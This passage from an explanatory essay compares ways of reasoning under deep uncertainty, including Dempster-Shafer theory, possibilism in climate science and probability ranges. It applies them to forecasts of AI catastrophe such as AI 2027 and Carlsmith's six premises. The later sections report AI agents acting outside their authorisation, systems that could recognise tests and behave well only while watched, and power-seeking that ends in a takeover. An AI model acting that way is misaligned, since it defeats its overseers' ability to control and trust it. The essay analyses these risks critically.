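or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. A sceptic who put the chance of a flaw at 99% would end up at about one in 90 million. Averaging the two figures can never take the credence below one in a billion or above one in a million, however many times someone doubts the doubts. To get outside that range, the sceptic would need a new reason to think that the catastrophe is more or less likely.

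## When no single probability can be defended

The dam council could use a base rate of one in five hundred for the case where its model was unsound. When a catastrophe has no agreed reference class, people can defend very different figures for that case. Some risk analysts and philosophers conclude that giving a single probability implies more knowledge than anyone has. They prefer to report the strength of the evidence on each side, list the possible outcomes, or give a range of probabilities.

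### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Dempster-Shafer theory assigns 1/6 of the weight to "star", because one face in six certainly has a star, and 2/6 to "blank", because two are certainly blank. The three hidden faces could be either, so the theory leaves their 3/6 uncommitted.

Lohn writes this as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and ignorance. Belief in a star is the first number, 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the second number, or 4/6. The gap between them is the ignorance, and it would close if someone revealed the die's hidden faces. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence in favour by the total evidence for and against, which gives 1/6 ÷ 3/6, or 1/3.

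Unlike credences, Beliefs in a claim and its denial don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but zero in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man by chance. The probability of his guilt is therefore somewhat above 0.8, as Lohn accepts, but we can't tell from the testimony how far above.

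### Discounting an unreliable source

If a source has reliability r, the theory adjusts its two numbers as follows:

discounted Belief = r × Belief

discounted Plausibility = 1 − r × (1 − Plausibility)

The first line reduces the evidence for the claim, the second reduces the evidence against it, and the amount removed from both is counted as ignorance.

In Lohn's example, an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. Since the expert admits no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility are both 0.2. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable changes the triplet from [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], which lowers Belief to 0.06 and raises Plausibility to 0.76.

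| Reliability of the expert | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Belief in the catastrophe falls in proportion to reliability, as the proportional answer recommends. But its plausibility rises, because the expert's evidence was mostly against a catastrophe and the analyst now trusts that evidence less too.

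In Ord and colleagues' formula, the credence equals the discounted Belief when the background probability is 0 and the discounted Plausibility when it is 1. These are therefore the lowest and highest credences open to someone who makes no claim about the background probability. For the dam model, with its 90% prediction and 60% reliability, they are 0.54 and 0.94. The council's base rate puts its credence at 0.541, close to the minimum. Multiplying a model's prediction by its reliability gives only the Belief, the lowest of these credences.

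A high Plausibility is easy to mistake for evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". But a worthless source gives a Plausibility of 1 both to a catastrophe and to its absence, and an invented disaster would score just as high. A minister who hears that a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.76 should ask for the Belief as well before becoming alarmed.

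Lohn's formula for the probability has a different weakness, which is that it gives the same answer for any reliability above zero. After the discount it gives 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.24), which is 0.2 again. In effect it assumes that the background probability equals the expert's probability. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 0.41 instead. Neither choice follows from the evidence, so the result still depends on an assumed background probability.

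The triplets are more helpful for finding out what people disagree about. Lohn shows that the sceptics who put AI catastrophe at 0.001 and the worried experts who put it at 0.25 could have exactly the same Belief in it:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Worried experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

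On these figures, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe and differ only over the case against it and how much is unknown. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. The worried experts gave weight to past cases of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

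Both groups had been asked only for a probability. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This takes almost no extra effort, but the answers may be less accurate than probabilities because experts have had less practice judging evidence this way.

### Combining sources that disagree

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of none, and a second is 20% and 80% certain. Dempster's rule multiplies their numbers. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's number is for catastrophe and the other's is for none. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance.

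The result depends on the rule, and even more on what the experts meant by the part they didn't assign to catastrophe. Lohn works out several versions:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "It won't happen" | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| "It won't happen", each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
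| "It won't happen", each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the second and fourth rows, trusting the experts less raises the combined Belief in catastrophe from 0.042 to 0.078. When two fully reliable experts both strongly doubt a catastrophe, their judgments reinforce each other. Discounting the experts weakens this combined evidence against catastrophe more than it weakens their small Beliefs in it. Belief therefore falls in proportion to reliability when there is one source, but not always when there are two.

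All these results assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. For the two discounted experts, it gives a Belief of 0.052 and a Plausibility of 0.75.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case where Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows 1% for a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards everything else as conflict and rescales what remains, so Belief in a tumour becomes 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

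The absurd result comes partly from the inputs. Each doctor gives zero weight to the other's main diagnosis, and the rule treats both doctors as perfectly reliable, which they can't be. If each is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives sensible Beliefs of about 0.47 in meningitis, 0.47 in concussion and 0.01 in a tumour. Without this discount, multiplying ordinary probabilities would produce the same absurdity as Dempster's rule. The example is still a serious warning about expert panels, because an analyst who takes each expert at face value may end up confident of something that none of them believes. Lohn concedes that the variety of rules, with their sometimes strange results, is an important shortcoming.

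A more basic Bayesian objection is that people need a single number to act on. Suppose the council's evidence gives a Belief of 0.06 that the dam will burst and 0.24 that it will hold. A council member who bets only as far as her Beliefs allow will pay up to $6 for a bet that returns $100 if the dam bursts, and up to $24 for one that returns $100 if it holds. Nobody can trap her into a certain loss, because the two bets together cost her at most $30 and return $100. But if someone offers her the first bet at $10 and later the second at $40, she will refuse both and miss a certain profit of $50. Anyone with a single credence would have accepted at least one.

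She could avoid this by considering the two offers together, if she knew both were coming. Katzav and colleagues also point out that the alternatives to probability have their own decision theories. However, these theories have to add something to the evidence, such as a rule for how much weight to give the worst case. The decision then depends on that addition, much as it would have depended on a disputed background probability.

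### Possibility without probability

Some philosophers of climate science would go further and stop giving numerical probabilities. Katzav and colleagues describe how such a number can mislead. A forecaster runs a weather model five times to predict the weather ten days ahead, and no run shows rain. If the forecaster reports the share of runs as the chance of rain, an event organiser hears "0%" and makes no plans for bad weather, although everyone knows the model is unreliable that far ahead.

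Possibilism is the view that climate models can show what could happen but usually not how probable it is. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk (where people know the probabilities) and uncertainty (where they don't). He argues that scientists can't reliably describe some systems, including the global climate, with probabilities, so they need a method for justifying claims about what is possible. This is difficult because a planner who counts only the outcomes that someone has shown to be possible may overlook a real danger, while one who counts everything that nobody has ruled out may never reach a worst case.

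By Betz's strict definition, a claim is possible if it is logically consistent with everything we know. One way to show this is to derive the claim from known facts, but climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false. The dam model might likewise treat the core as uniform earth when the engineers know it has layers of clay and gravel. A simulated burst might depend on that false assumption and be inconsistent with the facts about the real dam. Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, reports that Betz doubts whether anyone can show that the results of even the most advanced climate models are possible in this sense.

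Under the usual definition in philosophy, which is much looser, a claim is possible if nobody knows that it is false. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, thinks this definition counts far too many claims as possible. For example, as far as a six-year-old knows, the boy next door might have hacked her offline computer game while the computer was off. Someone who took every such possibility seriously could never reach a decision.

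His own definition adds a condition. A claim is possible if nobody knows that it is false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximately captures "the basic way things are" in the field, by which he means the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work. To meet the condition, a scientist has to show that something like the real mechanisms could bring the event about. His definition is stricter than the usual one but easier to satisfy than Betz's, because the scientist doesn't have to check the claim against every known fact.

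Forecasts of the next ice age illustrate the difference. In 1980 John Imbrie and his son published a two-equation model that predicted 23,000 more years of cooling if people did not interfere. They drew conclusions about their model and called it a useful basis for forecasting. Later models represented the atmosphere, oceans, ice sheets and their interactions, though still crudely. According to Katzav, scientists accepted only then that carbon dioxide emissions might delay the next ice age.

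### Antarctica and a metre of sea level

Katzav tests the rival definitions on one extreme scenario, in which Antarctica adds more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Floating ice shelves hold back much of the ice on the continent. If warming removed them, it would expose tall ice cliffs, which might collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. The highest estimates before 2016 left out this process and were about 0.45 metres. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard included it in an ice-sheet model and got more than a metre.

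Earlier researchers had assumed that ice cliffs higher than about 90 metres would collapse. In 2019 Fiona Clerc and colleagues calculated that if an ice shelf takes days or weeks to disappear, as the one they studied did, the ice has time to flow and only cliffs above about 540 metres would fail. Reviewers in 2020 described it as controversial whether the process happens at all.

| A scenario is possible if... | Is a metre from Antarctica by 2100 possible? |
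|---|---|
| nobody knows that it is false | Yes, and it already was before anyone modelled it |
| some evidence supports it | Yes, at least since 2016 |
| it is consistent with everything we know (Betz) | Nobody can show it, because computers can't yet work out everything known about ice, ocean and air |
| it is consistent with approximate knowledge of the mechanisms (Katzav) | Not established, because the mechanism is in dispute |

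Katzav argues that the first two definitions don't fit what the scientists were doing. If "possible" meant only that nobody knew the claim was false, DeConto and Pollard would have had nothing to prove, and Clerc's calculation would not have answered them. Other researchers also took the 2016 evidence seriously without accepting that it settled the question. His own definition explains both reactions.

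That is reasonable evidence about how climate scientists use the word, but weaker evidence about how a coastal city should use it, since the definition sets no standard for how close to the truth an approximation has to be. Katzav also acknowledges that his cases don't prove scientists always have his definition in mind. For the city, Katzav and colleagues recommend saying plainly that it is unclear whether the scenario is a serious one, instead of giving it a low probability.

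Geologists know roughly how rarely supervolcanoes erupt, so a low probability for an eruption by 2100 is well founded. But nobody knows whether runaway collapse of ice cliffs can happen at all. In Katzav's view, giving both events a low probability, such as 1%, would hide this difference in knowledge.

A Bayesian can reply that the two figures would respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the 1% for the ice cliffs combines a 3% chance that the process is real with a one in three chance that it would then add a metre in time. A study that proved the process real would raise the figure from 1% to 33%, while a study of one more old eruption would barely change the figure for the volcano. This answers the objection in principle, but only if the forecaster publishes the 3% and the one in three, and most forecasts give only the final number.

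### Dethier's criticism and Katzav's reply

Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that possibilism throws away information. He points out that all models simplify and many are still informative. Astronomers, for example, accurately predict the motion of planets with models that treat each planet as a point. He interprets possibilists as claiming that we can't learn about the real world from a climate model with false assumptions, and he thinks the record of old projections evaluated by Hausfather and colleagues shows otherwise.

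He also argues that possibilism would undermine the evidence that people have caused global warming. Each influence on the climate leaves a pattern. Greenhouse gases, for instance, warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere. Scientists take these patterns largely from climate models and then calculate which mixture of them best matches the measurements. If the models show only what is possible, the calculation can show only that people may have contributed to the warming, a far weaker conclusion than the IPCC's.

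Possibilism might even do worse with extreme outcomes, which are its main attraction for people who worry about catastrophe. Suppose a group of models behaves like random draws from the true distribution. The chance that at least one of n models produces an outcome from the most extreme 5% is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

and n has to be 14 before this passes one half. For the most extreme 1%, it takes 69 models. A possibilist who lists only what the models produced will probably miss such outcomes, whereas a probability distribution fitted to the same results has tails that say at least something about them.

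Katzav replies that Dethier has misread the argument as a complaint that models contain false assumptions. Katzav's objection is that scientists usually can't tell what a model's successes and failures imply for its other predictions, because the main tool for working that out is the model itself.

His example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Around 2010, the leading models produced a collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. The models were evidently wrong about something important, but nobody could calculate how the error affected their projections. Their success with average temperature did not help. Fitting a long-tailed distribution to their results would not have helped either, because all the models shared the fault.

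On the list of outcomes, Katzav answers that a possibilist can use evidence from outside the models, as scientists did with the ice cliffs. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Dethier's point about extremes.

Dethier and Katzav still disagree about the burden of proof. Dethier would trust a model's probabilities unless there is a specific reason not to. Katzav thinks the models' known problems with clouds, currents and natural variation are so widespread that anyone who offers a probability must first show that these problems don't affect it. Dethier has the better case for global average temperature over a few decades, because the old projections did well. No comparable record exists for a collapse of the Atlantic currents, so Katzav's caution is justified there. Neither case supports a rule for all climate predictions, and the attribution studies that Dethier defends are mostly about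 global average temperature.

### Degrees of possibility

Mathematicians have developed possibilism into a formal theory. Each outcome gets a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must get 1. The main difference from probability is that degrees of possibility don't add up. The possibility that A or B happens is the larger of the two:

possibility of (A or B) = max(possibility of A, possibility of B)

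If twelve climate models produce the same outcome, that outcome is rated fully possible, and a thirteenth model that produces it can't raise the rating. This is an advantage if the models share code, but a drawback if they are independent, because agreement among independent models is evidence for the outcome.

The theory also requires no starting odds. Under the theory, illness is fully possible after a positive medical test, however rare the illness is. This leaves out the most useful fact available when a base rate exists, but it matters little for an unprecedented disaster that has no base rate.

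In 2017 Gonéri Le Cozannet and colleagues applied possibility theory to sea level rise. The IPCC had judged it at least 66% likely that seas would rise by between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100 under RCP8.5. Le Cozannet's team treated that range as fully possible and gave anything outside it a degree of possibility of at most 0.34, up to limits of 1.5, 2 or 5 metres taken from different studies. Katzav and colleagues cited this as a useful example in 2021, but Katzav now objects to it because a degree of 0.34 means a probability of up to 34%, and planners should regard a one in three chance as fully possible.

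His alternative keeps degrees below 1 for scenarios that scientists have not yet shown to be possible, such as the collapsing ice cliffs. But every scenario they have shown to be possible gets the same degree, 1. A dam with a one in ten chance of bursting is then rated the same as a dam with a one in ten thousand chance, and a council with money for one repair needs to know which is more likely to burst. Katzav notes that people informally rank possibilities as more or less remote, and that the formal theory does not yet include such a ranking.

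### Ranges of probability

A less drastic alternative is to keep probabilities but give more than one. For the die, the hidden faces could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the probability of a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6. (These bounds match Belief and Plausibility here, but Lohn warns that they can differ once someone has combined conflicting sources.) The evidence allows every probability that the hidden faces could produce, and the range doesn't imply that the middle is more likely than the ends.

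Published studies gave conflicting probability distributions for climate sensitivity. In 2007, Jim Hall and colleagues drew an envelope around the whole set instead of averaging them. Katzav and colleagues consider the envelope better than a single distribution because it shows the disagreement. But it covers only existing distributions, so if all the studies share an error, the truth may lie outside it.

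The council can use the formula for credence to calculate a range, varying the reliability of its model and the background probability while keeping the model's own figure at 90%.

| Reliability | Background probability | Probability of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 54% |
| 50% to 70% | 0.2% to 5% | 45% to 65% |
| 20% to 70% | Anything | 18% to 98% |
| Anything | Anything | 0% to 100% |

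Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a flood would cost £100 million and the council cares only about the expected cost. A £2 million repair that prevents the flood is worth buying if the probability of a burst is above 2%, so even the third row's range of 18% to 98% is enough to justify it. A £30 million spillway is worth buying if the probability is above 30%. The second row's range justifies that too, but the third row's does not settle the question because it includes probabilities both below and above 30%.

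The last row can't guide any decision, and evidence can't improve it. If new evidence is three times as likely when the dam is going to burst as when it isn't, it moves a range of 10% to 90% up to between 25% and 96%. It doesn't change a range of 0% to 100%, because every probability in between can still be reached from some starting probability, so someone who admits every starting probability can't learn from the evidence. To get a usable range, the council has to exclude some background probabilities as unreasonable. That takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single probability, but it can be less exact.

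The two groups' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 25%. Policymakers can adopt any precaution worth taking at 0.1%, and reject any not worth taking even at 25%, without deciding which group is right. Most disputed policies probably fall between these two cases, and to judge them policymakers have to examine how each group reached its figure.

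## Judging forecasts of an AI catastrophe step by step

A forecast that AI will end in catastrophe usually combines a model of how soon AI systems will outperform people with a model of whether people will be able to control them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a figure for each in an interview covered by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. He sees about a 50% chance that superintelligence, an AI smarter than people in every field, will exist by 2029, and about a 70% chance that the current course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction. He could be right about the date but badly wrong about the outcome, so each figure needs its own evidence.

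### The timeline model behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe how a fictional company automates its own programming and then builds a superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills everyone. So detailed a story is bound to be unlikely as a whole. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepts this trade-off in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks it is still valuable to work through specific hypotheses. The authors add that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. (A year can be the likeliest one even if most of the probability falls after it.)

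One milestone in the story, the superhuman coder, is specific enough to forecast separately. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it as an AI system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method of predicting when it will arrive extends the trend in AI systems' time horizons, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

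The method needs a starting horizon, a target horizon and a growth rate. The best public system in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, and Lifland thought ten years. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for 2019–2025 and three and a half months since 2024. They also had to guess whether that pace would last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would last, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

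The table shows how much these choices matter. It counts 2,000 hours as a year's work and leaves out the model's later adjustments for cost, for unreleased systems and for AI's help with AI research.

| How the horizon grows | Months to reach six weeks | Months to reach ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 70 | 114 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 29 | 37 |

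METR's data restrict the choice of row only loosely, and the choice of column not at all, so the dates in the table still run from 2027 to 2034.

The forecasters preferred a second method. They estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks, and then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. For example, a superhuman coder has to handle huge codebases and work without anyone checking each step. Leaving out the gap in time horizon, the median estimates for the other six gaps add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, about 25 for Lifland, and about 62 for two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Nobody can check these figures yet, because they describe a technology that doesn't exist.

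After considering everything, Lifland gave a median arrival date of 2030 for the superhuman coder, Jurkovic 2028 and the FutureSearch forecasters 2033. Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters thought it could easily arrive after 2035. Jurkovic favoured an early date, though with an 80% range that ended in 2040.

### What titotal found

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and he objects most strongly to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The curve therefore reaches any horizon, even a trillion years, within that time, whatever the starting point. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The simulation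 still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, although the median moved to 2035.

He also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They fit about equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With other defensible choices about which data to trust, he drew six curves whose predictions for the superhuman coder range from arrival within a year to no arrival at all.

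Some of his other criticisms concerned errors that the forecasters accepted:

- A graph that they had shared widely did not come from the model.
- They had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. They had chosen the date themselves, partly by intuition.
- The code overstated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Where the forecasters intended a speed-up of 1.87 times at the halfway point, for example, it could give 3.06.

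The last error alone had made the median about nine months earlier. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reports the combined effect of all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

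The group disputes most of the rest. Its members say they never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They also now endorse an argument for acceleration that their original forecast mentioned only with reservations. They reason that an AI better than people at everything could do any task a person can, however long it takes, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the doubling must speed up at some point.

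This argument assumes that such an AI will arrive, and it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or whether 10% is the right amount. The comparison with intuition is fair, but the best available model can still be unreliable. If correcting errors moves the median by more than two years within months of publication, nobody should rely on the model to pick a year. Lifland distrusted his model enough to give 2030 as his own median when an early version gave December 2028, and he now thinks the later date looks better.

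### Grading the forecast

The AI 2027 scenario made enough specific predictions about 2025 that AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could grade them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | In the scenario | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
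| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The scenario allowed 21 months, from April 2025 to the start of 2027, for AI to take over coding. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until about December 2027. The authors expect computing power to grow more slowly in future, which moves their estimate to mid-2028.

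The forecasters' grade averages several categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The coding time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph that the public had seen. The forecasters also graded themselves and did not compare the scenario with a simple rule. On the coding test, a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5 points, while the scenario was off by 10.5, which gives it a skill score of −3.2.

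Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. But it had dropped the older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so some of the improvement may come from the change in the list. It conceded that a prediction about how much the public would care about AI was badly wrong, and that China's government had probably not merged the country's AI projects as the story described.

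Kokotajlo has a longer record than this. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026. Scott Alexander, one of his co-authors on the scenario, reviews it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and considers it astonishingly accurate, with some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. This record is evidence of skill, but somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because many people publish forecasts and the public hears mostly about those whose forecasts came true.

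### New methods and other forecasters

The project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. AI reaches it when the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

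The later update added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, so AI adds 100% to their speed. He assumed that this addition doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or an addition of 1,900%. Growing from 100% to 1,900% takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

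Nobody knows the current uplift well. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4x on average, while a METR study measured between 1.04x and 1.2x. The staff probably overestimate it, and METR thinks its own figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

| Current uplift | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 33 |
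| 1.04 | 44 |

A third method extrapolates revenue. AI Futures Project is somewhat encouraged that all three methods give similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. An older forecast shows how much one input can matter. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the price of computing power and spending on it quite well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates give a 4-fold and a 240-fold improvement.

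The project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Companies or governments may slow it down, so the forecast dates are conditional, like warming projections under RCP8.5. An unconditional forecast would also have to account for the chance of a slowdown.

Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

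Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a 2025 survey in which the errors were less uniform. Respondents overestimated the end-of-year score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks have misled everyone. Most benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, while real work is messier. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than either predicted. A few months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but his evidence comes from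 the kind of work a superhuman coder would have to do, which makes it more relevant than another benchmark score.

Opinions still differ widely on whether an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance at somewhat under 50%, lower than the latest estimate from Kokotajlo's group. He notes that in exponential growth a small change in acceleration can move a date a long way.

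So the record gives good reason to expect fast progress, but little support for forecasts of a particular year. A forecast for the next fifty years depends less on these disputes, because even in the slowest row of the first table, AI reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon in 2034. Someone who doubts that AI will outperform people by 2070 needs a reason to think that the trend will stop, or that time horizons measure the wrong thing.

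### Carlsmith's six premises

None of this shows that capable AI would escape human control. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for that outcome into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help them. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

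| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Relevant record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Scored forecasts of AI progress |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Sales of today's AI agents |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | Tests and incidents with weaker systems |
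| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Only far smaller incidents |
| 5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | None |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, and it is partly a question of values |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

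The timeline models bear on the first premise. If AI 2027 removed all doubt about that premise, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Certainty about the second premise as well would raise it to 9.9%. His revised figure is higher than that, so he must have also become more pessimistic about control, or counted routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

An early date could also raise the later probabilities, because it would leave less time to learn how to control the systems. Zvi says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. The two models are therefore connected, but someone still has to estimate how much an extra five years would help.

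Carlsmith's second premise has the best support. AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, was bringing in more than $500 million a year within months of its release. The premise concerns much more capable and possibly more dangerous systems, but companies seem unlikely to lose interest in them.

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorisation. These incidents mainly support the third premise, because the companies were trying to build systems that respect limits and did not fully succeed. They support the fourth premise more weakly, since none caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage, and an agent can exceed its instructions without seeking power.

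Safety tests check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against smaller events, as leaks can be used to check a forecast that a dam will fail. A very capable system might be easier to control because it understands instructions better, or harder to control because it can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. If it can recognise tests in this way, good behaviour in them is only weak evidence of safety. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* makes the related complaint that the scenario's predictions about benchmarks and revenue can be graded, but nobody yet has a comparable measure of whether a system's goals are the intended ones.

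Like the rise of smoke from a burning modern city, the fifth premise strongly affects the final result but has not been tested by any smaller event. The companies stopped the agents they had disclosed, but those agents were much less capable than the systems in the argument.

### Whether these estimates have any basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a justified probability for extinction from AI. They say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a personal judgement backed by a good track record.

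Car insurers can use past cases to estimate risk accurately enough to set a price, even though their estimates might differ by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. Political events are harder to classify. Forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

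A theory can support a probability estimate without past cases if it describes the situation well enough. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts and searching them in an unknown order. Astronomers can similarly use a model to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a system as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address the loss of control.

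That leaves judgement as the basis for a forecast. They read the reasons that participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

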